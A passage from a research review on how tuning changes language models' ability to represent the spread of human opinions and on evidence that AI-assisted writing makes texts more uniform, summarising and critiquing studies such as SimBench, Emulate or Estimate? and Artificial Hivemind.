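| 13B | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 32B | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered the score at every model size. Preference optimization then raised it for the two larger models, which suggests that preference tuning doesn't always make models less representative.

The effect of tuning depended on how much people disagreed. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when people split evenly. They sorted the questions into bins by this measure and averaged the change in score from base to tuned model in each bin. Tuning improved scores by up to 40 points where people agreed. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement grew (r = −0.942) and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, above which tuning made scores worse.

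An entropy of 0.8 represents a fairly ordinary level of disagreement. On a yes-or-no question, it corresponds to a split of about 76% to 24%. On a question with four options, the split could be 56%, 25%, 12% and 7%.

Part of this pattern comes from the scoring. Suppose the average distance between people's answers and an even split is 0.35 in some dataset. A model that always gives an even split would score 100 on a question where people are evenly divided, and −114 on a four-option question where they all agree. If base models spread their answers more evenly than tuned models do, they will do better on divisive questions, even if they spread their answers just as evenly on every other question. The high correlation is also based on averages over many questions, but in a regression on individual questions, entropy, dataset and model together explained only 17% of the variation in distance.

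Hu and colleagues also measured the two kinds of model differently. They read the base models' letter probabilities, but asked the tuned models to state what percentage of the group would choose each option, because every tuned model they checked did much better that way. Many tuned models scored far below zero on letter probabilities. Using different methods is a sensible way to get the best from each model, but the 13 comparisons therefore measure the combined effect of tuning and a change of task. The tuned models would have looked far worse if the researchers had used letter probabilities for both.

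Hu and colleagues tried to separate the harm that tuning does by lowering entropy from its other effects. They estimated that tuning lowers the normalised entropy of a model's prediction by 0.11, and that a full unit of entropy adds 15.6 points. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, which they report as −1.74 points. The remaining, direct effect was +6.46 points, for a total of +4.72.

Hu and colleagues suggest that the direct effect comes from better instruction-following. It must also include whatever tuned models gained from stating percentages, since no tuned model in the comparison used the other method. The split therefore supports the idea that losing variety does harm, but +6.46 is not an estimate of what tuning alone contributes. Hu and colleagues attribute the harm to the contrast between forward and reverse KL, but as an earlier section explained, that contrast is less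 decisive than the usual labels imply.

Centaur is Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on Psych-101, a large collection of people's answers from psychology experiments. It scored 8.5 on SimBench, compared with 1.2 for the base model and 16.6 for the ordinary tuned version. Like a base model, Centaur did better as human disagreement grew, while the ordinary tuned version did best on questions where people agreed.

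The order was different at the smaller size. Minitaur, the 8-billion-parameter version trained on human choices, scored 14.5, while the base model scored 4.1 and the version trained to be a helpful assistant scored −0.2, even though the assistant had the advantage of stating percentages. This agrees with the experiments by Skobelev and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on survey answers restored the right variety.

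### Answering as people or predicting their answers

Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emulate or Estimate?* that studies of model opinions disagree partly because they mix up two tasks. In emulation, a model answers as one person at a time, and researchers add up the answers to see whether they match the population. In estimation, the model directly states what share of the population would give each answer.

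A model can be good at one and bad at the other. Suppose a survey asks people how worried they are about paying their bills. The table uses invented shares.

| | Very | Somewhat | Not very | Not at all | TVD | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 35% | 25% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Tuned model, estimation | 28% | 38% | 24% | 10% | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Tuned model, emulation | 6% | 94% | 0% | 0% | 0.59 | 0.69 |
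| Base model, emulation | 22% | 30% | 28% | 20% | 0.13 | 0.31 |

The tuned model's estimate is almost perfect. But when researchers ask it to answer as a member of the public, it answers "somewhat" in nearly every conversation, because that is the most common answer and therefore the best single guess. One conversation contains no information about how often the model has given that answer in others. The same gap appeared in the earlier tests, where models could describe a distribution but not sample from it.

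Grief-Albert and colleagues tested both tasks on three pairs of base and tuned models. They used 59 four-option questions about the economy from a Pew survey of September 2019. The models had to match the general public and six groups: Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, Protestants and people with high incomes.

For emulation, each model gave 100 free-text answers per question without being shown the answer options. The base models continued an interview transcript, while the tuned models were told to answer as a survey participant. Another language model assigned each answer to an option, and its choices matched a human annotator's on 74% of a sample. The table shows the average error over the seven populations.

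| Model | Emulation, TVD | Emulation, Wasserstein | Estimation, TVD | Estimation, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.263 | 0.457 | 0.236 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3 14B, tuned | 0.458 | 0.703 | 0.213 | 0.422 |
| OLMo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.415 | 0.278 | 0.605 |
| OLMo 3 7B, tuned | 0.372 | 0.573 | 0.285 | 0.603 |
| OLMo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.443 | 0.223 | 0.460 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B, tuned | 0.427 | 0.643 | 0.185 | 0.347 |
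| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | not tested | 0.142 | 0.267 |
| Even split | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

The base models were better at emulation on both measures, for every pair and every population. The tuned models' answers repeated each other more, with 8 to 14 times as much overlap in two-word phrases, even though the researchers had raised these models' temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety. The base models also did better on a separate test that used letter probabilities, at every size of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

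The base models did better than the tuned models, but the tuned models did poorly. On total variation distance, the base models beat an even split in only 11 of 21 comparisons. On Wasserstein distance, they beat it in 20 of 21, which means that when their answers differed from people's, they tended to be close on the scale.

The tuned models mostly estimated answers better than their base models, except in the smallest pair, where the two versions were nearly tied and both did worse than an even split. The tuned 7B model estimated the general public's answers better than its base model did (a distance of 0.175 against 0.235), but its estimates for very conservative people were much worse (0.370 against 0.268).

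Estimation with a capable tuned model is the better choice for someone who wants only the percentages. On both measures, the tuned OLMo 3.1 32B estimated the shares more accurately than any base model emulated them, and the tuned Qwen3 14B did so on total variation distance. Emulation is needed when someone wants the answers themselves, such as interview responses or dialogue for a simulated town. A program could pick options at random in the proportions a tuned model estimates, but this wouldn't produce what each person says.

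For each pair of the six groups, Grief-Albert and colleagues also compared the gap between the model's answers with the gap between people's answers. Base models shrank the gaps to about 70% of their real size, while tuned models roughly doubled them. If two groups' real answers were 20 points apart, a typical base model would put them about 14 points apart and a typical tuned model about 40.

The base models also showed more accurately which groups differ most. Their distances correlated with the human distances at 0.61 to 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the tuned models. This is evidence that base models do more than spread their answers evenly, since an even split would make all groups identical.

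The base models' true figure may be lower than 70%, because each distribution came from only about 80 usable answers. With samples that small, two groups with identical views would be about 0.1 apart by chance alone.

SimBench found that, in the estimation task, the five best models were less accurate for specific groups than for whole populations on the same questions. Accuracy fell most for groups defined by religious practice (9.9 points) and least for men and women (1.2 points). The researchers had picked questions on which groups disagree most, so the losses on ordinary questions are probably smaller.

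### One assistant playing many people?

Grief-Albert and colleagues suggest that the persona selection model, a theory Marks and colleagues proposed in 2026, may explain the tuned models' results. According to this theory, a base model can write as many different characters, and tuning makes it write as one of them, a helpful assistant. A tuned model asked to answer as a Republican therefore gives an assistant's impression of a Republican, and repeated requests produce variations of the same impression. The theory would also explain why tuned models do well at estimation, since a helpful assistant answers factual questions with the best information it has.

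They also mention a simpler possibility, that tuning lowers entropy and no character is involved. This explains more of the results than it may seem to, because an estimation question has one best answer, and a model that concentrates its probability on that answer does well, but in emulation the same concentration removes the minority answers.

Lower entropy can also exaggerate or understate differences between groups. Suppose 60% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans support a policy, a gap of 20 points. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, which raises support to 69% among Democrats and lowers it to 31% among Republicans, so the gap nearly doubles to 38 points. If 90% and 80% support the policy, the same change gives 99% and 94%, and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 5.

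Researchers could test these explanations on existing data. If lower entropy alone explains the change, tuned models should exaggerate differences mainly where two groups have different favourite answers and shrink them where the favourites are the same. If an assistant is acting out stereotypes, differences should also grow on questions where both groups lean the same way, and a group's favourite answer may change. Grief-Albert and colleagues propose examining the models' internals to see whether answers for different groups pass through shared representations.

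Lower entropy is enough to explain the survey results, but it does not explain some of the evidence in earlier sections. Tuning often changed which random number a model favoured, and Samanta and colleagues found that after tuning, a hundred different openings led to nearly the same distribution. A single default character would fit both findings, but so would other kinds of shift, and a model's choice of random numbers is weak evidence about political identity.

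### Knowledge of population statistics

Estimating people's answers well depends on knowing facts about people. In SimBench, eight models' scores correlated strongly with their results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (r = 0.94), but only moderately with their results on competition mathematics (r = 0.48). Extra reasoning before answering made little difference.

In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of knowledge directly, using US data on health, income, education, crime and other subjects. In one version of the test, they asked the model questions such as whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, and read the probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no". In the other, the model chose a range for the probability, such as 5% to 10%.

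Plečko and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of five models on 94 tasks, each of which asks how a yes-or-no outcome varies with two to five traits, such as how diabetes varies with age and income. On average, the tuned version matched or beat the base version in all five pairs, although it did worse on some individual tasks. They conclude that tuning makes no substantial difference to models' knowledge of these relationships.

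This seems to conflict with SimBench, where tuned models did very badly when the researchers read their letter probabilities, but the scoring may explain the difference. Plečko and colleagues also compare each model with simple guesses, but they raise every negative score to zero. A tuned model that is confidently wrong therefore gets the same score as a base model that splits its answers evenly, so the scores can reflect the gains from tuning but not all of the losses.

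The best open models averaged only 17 out of 100 on these tasks with the first kind of question and 33 with the second. On a subset of the tasks, giving the national rate for every group would have scored 46, more than GPT-4.1 or any other model tested. Models' estimates may be roughly right about how common diabetes is overall but wrong about how much it varies between groups.

Plečko and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on 2,500 short stories about individuals whose traits matched the national data, but saw few consistent gains. Skobelev and colleagues had much more success with survey answers, probably because their training examples had the same form as the test. Learning a proportion from thousands of separate stories seems to be harder.

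A model's estimates can be stable but wrong. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models for the probability that a described traveller would choose each of 300 US airports. When they repeated a request, the top destinations on a model's list quickly stabilized. But different models gave very different lists, and even Llama models of different sizes seldom agreed on the top five. The study had no human data to compare the lists with, but lists that differ this much for the same travellers cannot all be right.

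### Old surveys and missing base models

Grief-Albert and colleagues used a Pew survey from 2019, but the models' training data runs to 2024 or 2025. Views on the economy may have changed in between, so a model's answers could differ from the survey because they match opinion in a later year. This affects base and tuned models alike, but it makes small errors hard to interpret.

Another problem with old surveys is that their results may be in the training data. Hu and colleagues think this had little effect on SimBench, because most of the raw answers are in specialised data files and the models scored well below 100 even on well-known surveys. But survey organisations also publish their main percentages in ordinary reports, and a model that had learned those figures could score well without being able to predict answers to a new question. A survey conducted after the models were trained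 would be a better test.

Companies have not released base versions of their most capable models, so nobody outside the companies can tell how much of Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy at estimation comes from tuning rather than from its size and training data. The largest pairs of base and tuned models in these studies have about 70 billion parameters. In SimBench, the benefits of tuning grew with model size, so results from small models may understate the benefits for the largest ones.

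The multiple-choice format is another limitation, since few people use chatbots to fill in questionnaires. Santurkar and colleagues left open whether the leanings they measured would appear in ordinary conversation, where a model can describe several opinions instead of choosing one.

### The range of views in an open answer

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes a model whose answers match a population's distribution from one that presents all reasonable views in a single answer. It calls the second property Overton pluralism, after the Overton window, the range of opinions acceptable in public debate. A model can have either property without the other. For example, ten answers that each give one opinion could match a population perfectly, but ten identical answers that each describe every opinion would not, because they don't vary.

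Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured this range with 1,208 participants chosen to resemble the US population. Participants wrote their own views on some of 60 questions, voted on one another's statements, and rated how well answers by eight tuned models represented their perspective. The researchers used the votes to group participants with similar views. A view counted as covered if the people who held it rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

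Participants' answers to a question about gun control, for example, contained six distinct views. An answer that covered two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33. If 66% of participants held those two views, a second score that weights each view by its popularity would be 0.66.

The eight models' average coverage ranged from 0.35 to 0.41. A model that covered exactly one view per question would have scored 0.17, so the models typically represented more than one. Different models covered different views, so the score rose to 0.69 when a view counted as covered if at least one of the eight represented it.

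The weighted scores count against the idea that tuned models just repeat the majority opinion. An answer that satisfied only the largest group on each question would have scored 0.52. Seven of the eight models scored less than that, so they often failed to satisfy the people with the most common view. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings in large groups may vary more, which would make the threshold of 4 harder to reach.

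Grief-Albert and colleagues cite this study as further evidence that tuned models under-represent the range of human views. The study supports that claim, but it included no base models, so it cannot show that tuning is the cause.

*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* argues that tuning may widen the range of views within an answer. The paper argues that most of the apparent loss of diversity after tuning occurs because tuned models leave out irrelevant and unhelpful material and write longer answers that combine what several base-model answers would contain. Suppose a base model is asked ten times whether to rent or buy a home, and recommends renting four times, buying three times and waiting three times. A tuned model might give ten similar answers that each discuss all three options, so the answers vary less but each reader sees more views.

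This could explain part of the drop in variety that Karouzos and colleagues, among others, measured by comparing whole answers. It cannot explain the survey results, because a model that picks one option cannot also mention the others.

A model could cover every opinion people hold while also listing many that nobody holds, so *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends measuring validity alongside coverage. If people hold six views and a model lists eight, four of which people hold, its coverage is 4/6 and its validity is 4/8. Both figures depend on whose views the researchers collected.

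*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) compared model answers with the claims people made in real discussions, and found that models covered fewer of those claims once the user had revealed a belief.

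## Observations of deployed models and AI-assisted writing

By studying finished products, such as chatbots and tools that suggest improvements to emails, researchers can test current models on real requests and see what happens when people write with them. But researchers usually can't access the base models behind these products, so they can't tell whether a pattern in a model's output came from pretraining, tuning or the product's settings.

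### Similar answers from rival companies

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) introduces Infinity-Chat, a collection of 26,070 open-ended prompts. The researchers started with 37,426 short English requests that people had sent to GPT-4, and used GPT-4o to select those with more than one good answer. About 58% of the selected prompts ask for creative writing and 15% for help with brainstorming.

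Their main test collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 of the prompts, with a temperature of 1 and a top-p cut-off of 0.9. To compare the answers, they used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The usual measure of similarity between two lists a and b is the cosine:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (|a| |b|),

where |a| is the square root of the sum of a's squared numbers. The lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), for example, have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96. Identical lists have a cosine of 1.

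In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same prompt was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. DeepSeek-V3, made by a Chinese company, and GPT-4o, made by an American one, averaged 0.81. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our".

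Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers to each prompt and picked out the 50 most similar. On average, these came from about eight different models. If every model had its own distinct way of answering, all 50 would have come from a single model.

### How similar should answers to one prompt be?

A similarity of 0.8 is hard to interpret without a suitable comparison. Answers to different prompts scored only 0.1 to 0.2, but two answers to the same question share a topic and usually a format, so they will score much higher even if their ideas differ. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that this comparison only gives a sense of the scale.

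In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison using answers from 43 of the models in Jiang and colleagues' original study. They compared pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same prompt, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. In the original study, at least 61% of all same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8. Much, but not all, of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question.

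Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute the original paper's best-known example. The paper described the models' metaphors about time as two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". In the answers from the 43 models, 90% used the river and only 3% used weaving, so the models agreed on one idea even more than the paper suggested. Time was an unusually favourable example, because it was one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested on newer models.

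Neither study measured how often *people* compare time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to find out how people answer such prompts, but suspected that chatbots had written most of the answers.

*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.857 between one model's answers to the same prompt, 0.750 between different models' answers and 0.657 between different people's. The fairest comparison is between different models and different people, which gives a gap of about 0.09, rather than the 0.20 between one model and different people. The models' answers were more alike than the human answers in every language except Basque, where the reverse was true. The human figure comes from only about three people per prompt.

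Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to people and models. The models' answers were much more alike than the people's, even after controlling for how the answers were structured. According to Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, the study covered 22 chatbots and 102 people, and a typical chatbot scored as well as the average person or slightly better.

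Models from different companies thus seem more alike than people are, at least in what they write about. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, found that models' texts are similar in meaning but differ in form, which embedding similarity hides. The difference in form would explain how the classifiers in an earlier section could tell models apart by their wording.

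### Why would rival models agree?

One explanation is shared training data, since developers collect many of the same web pages and, as with OLMo 3, may train on other models' answers. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data sources and contamination by model-written text as possible causes but leave the question open.

Shared methods are another reason for similarity between models. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a study of whether models' legal judgements match people's, cites similar architectures, the common objective of predicting the next token, and overlapping tuning procedures.

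Shared methods could make models' answers agree even without shared tuning data. Suppose 40% of people would compare time to a river and the rest would each make a different comparison. Two people would then give the same answer 16% of the time. If two companies each trained a model on human text and then sharpened it until it produced the river comparison 90% of the time, the two models would give the same answer at least 81% of the time.

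If models learn from one another's output, they should sometimes agree on choices that are rare among people, such as the name Elara, whereas sharpening would produce agreement mainly on choices that people already favour. Both may be happening, and outsiders can't easily separate their effects without knowing what training data each company used.

### Essays written with a chatbot

Similar answers matter less if people rewrite them or use only parts of them. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* tested what people do when they have a chatbot available. It asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, randomly assigning 45 to write alone and letting the other 55 use GPT-4o mini however they liked.

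Twenty-eight of the 55 used the chatbot lightly, mostly for information or advice, and 12 of the 55 refused to let it write any of their essay. The rest had it generate much of the text. A language model then classified each essay as arguing yes, arguing no or staying neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so a share of 30%, for example, would rise to about 51%.

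Heavy users also rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with their essays as people who wrote without a chatbot. Light users' ratings and essay content were similar to those of people who wrote without one.

The headline figure is weaker evidence than it may seem because the researchers randomised only access to the chatbot. People chose how much to use it, and those with no strong opinion about money and happiness may have been more likely to let it write the essay. Comparing the full randomised groups of 55 and 45 people would have avoided this problem, though it would have mixed light and heavy use.

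### Revising essays from 2021

A second experiment removed choice as a factor. It used essays about self-driving cars that 86 university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised their essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the same first drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku to compare each model's revision with the student's.

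They turned every draft into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers, and used principal component analysis to plot the embeddings in two dimensions. The axes of the plot are the direction in which the texts differ most and the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining difference. They then drew an arrow from each first draft to its revision. The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions, while the models' arrows were longer and pointed mostly the same way, into a region with no human essays.

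A gap on such a map is real, because flattening can't move points further apart. Overlap is less informative, because two texts that look close may differ in the directions the map leaves out. In Schaeffer and colleagues' metaphors, two components captured only 25% to 41% of the variation. The first experiment used a different method, t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbours together but can distort the distances between groups, so the separate cluster of heavy users' essays on that map is weaker evidence of a real gap.

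None of these 86 students had written an essay that fell in the empty region, but newspaper columnists writing about self-driving cars might have. The students were also revising their own work, and people usually change a stranger's essay more freely than their own. Professional editors working on the same drafts would have been a fairer comparison for the models.

The size of the shift depended heavily on the instruction. According to the paper, even "minimal" edits caused large shifts, but the prompt for those edits told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length. Requests to revise only for grammar had much smaller effects. With one embedding model and no expert comments, Gemini's shift was 0.039 for grammar edits and 0.347 for "minimal" ones, and GPT-5 mini's shifts were 0.051 and 0.240.

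Embeddings can also miss important changes. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons. When asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which reverses the student's reasoning. The embedding might barely move, because the two versions have the same topic and similar wording. But it could move a long way if a model made an essay more formal without changing its argument. The map therefore shows that the models changed the essays in a common direction, but not how much their meaning changed.

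### Less variety in complexity

Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) measured style more directly in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, using more than 880,000 texts. The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. Their complexity score averages five features, including the proportion of distinct words, the number of words that occur only once, and the distance between grammatically linked words. They then calculated the variance of this score to measure how much the texts differ in complexity.

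The rewriting experiment used 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers from arXiv, a site where scientists post their work. All were written before ChatGPT's release. Three models rewrote each text, and the researchers report that variance fell by 21% to 50%. The table shows the changes for two of the prompts, one asking the model to rephrase the text and one asking for the best syntax and grammar.

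| Model | Abstracts, rephrase | Abstracts, grammar | Stories, rephrase | Stories, grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | −21% | −18% | −16% | −24% |
| GPT-3.5 | −22% | −21% | −31% | −25% |
| Llama 3 70B | −29% | +23% | −51% | −24% |

The one increase and the 16% fall were not statistically significant. Variance is based on squared differences, so halving it reduces the typical distance from the average by only about 29%.

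The experiment compares the same texts before and after these models rewrite them, so it is good evidence that their rewriting makes texts more uniform in complexity. It may overstate the effect on real writers, who can reject a model's suggestions, and the three models are now old.

Sourati and colleagues also tracked the monthly variance in Reddit stories, local news articles and arXiv abstracts, starting in 2018. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the trend turned downward or became steeper in all three. Only the news articles also showed an immediate drop.

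Other causes could have contributed to this trend. The variance of the abstracts was already falling before ChatGPT, although it fell nearly three times as fast afterwards. The mix of authors and subjects on each site may also have changed.

To look for a closer link, the researchers used a detector to estimate how many texts were AI-written each month and tested whether past AI use helped predict later changes in variance. It did for the abstracts and stories but not for the news articles. The forecast for the stories used the previous 20 months of AI use, which is a lot for data that ends two years after ChatGPT's release. Even a reliable forecast would not show that AI use caused the fall, because something else could have caused both.

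### Toward the middle, or toward somewhere else?

These effects are usually called "homogenization", which could mean that texts cluster more closely around their existing average, like the narrowed model's film scores in the first section, or around a different point. If personal pronouns averaged 8% of the words in a set of essays, for example, a model could bring every essay closer to 8% or closer to 3%.

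The 2021 essays fit the second description better. When the three models made general revisions, they cut pronouns by 40% to 60% on average and increased adjectives by 57% to 90%, whereas the students' own revisions typically changed each part of speech by less than 5%. The arrows on the map also point mostly in one direction. If the essays had moved toward the middle, the averages would have stayed about the same and the arrows would have pointed inward from all sides.

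Sourati and colleagues found a similar tilt when they trained classifiers to guess authors' traits from their writing. After a model rewrote the texts, the classifiers became less accurate, and their errors consistently leaned toward labeling authors as older, male or Democratic. However, the texts for these three traits were speeches from the US Congress, so the classifiers had learned what older or Democratic politicians sound like. The result shows a shift in style, but is weak evidence that models write like any particular group of ordinary people.

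The trend over time was also both a narrowing and a shift, since the variance of the complexity features fell while their average rose. Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), a summary for journalists, says that use of language models reduced the complexity of language, but the variation in complexity fell, not complexity itself.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* compared two peer reviews of each of about 9,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One review was by a person, and the other was classed by a detector as entirely AI-written. The AI-written reviews gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13 on a scale from 0 to 10. They were more than twice as likely to comment on whether others could reproduce the work, and less likely to comment on its clarity. Differences between the papers can't explain these results,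 because both reviews in each pair covered the same paper. However, reviewers who have a chatbot write their reviews may differ from those who don't.

Opinions and ideas sometimes become more conventional. The heavy users' essays were more often neutral, which is midway between yes and no but may not be the most common human position. The river is a very old metaphor for time, so models that choose it may be exaggerating a human preference. Similarly, in the earlier comparison of human and model prose, tuned models combined a distinctive style with predictable content.

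### Better texts, less variety

AI assistance can improve each text and still make a group of texts less varied. Suppose ten students working alone would each write a mediocre poem on a different subject, but with a chatbot's help they each write a good poem about a lighthouse.

*AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on why AI-assisted texts seem alike, summarises an experiment that Doshi and Hauser published in 2024. In the experiment, 293 people wrote short stories, either alone or with ideas from an AI model. Some could get up to five ideas, and readers rated their stories 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness than stories written without AI. The less creative writers gained the most in novelty, about 10.7%. But the stories written with AI ideas were also more similar to one another.

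Writers have little reason to avoid a tool that improves their work, and most can't see how similar other people's writing has become. The loss of variety mainly affects people who read many texts, such as teachers, editors and competition judges.

de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared creative work done with and without generative AI. They found a small but statistically significant increase in similarity, which did not seem to be due to journals favouring positive results. A conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives the effect as d = 0.334, or about a third of a standard deviation. If the similarity scores follow bell curves with equal spread, a randomly chosen score from AI-assisted work would be higher than one from unassisted work about 59% of the time.

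The effect was larger when people had to solve a specific problem, such as improving public transport, than when they answered very open questions, such as what a paperclip could be used for. Dolan also reports a small effect outside the laboratory, found by comparing essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common. These comparisons have the same weakness as the trend after ChatGPT's release, because other things changed over the same period.

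De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that people's ideas remain more alike in later tasks done without AI. Only a few of the studies tested this, so the finding is tentative. If it holds up, studies of AI-assisted texts alone will miss part of the effect.
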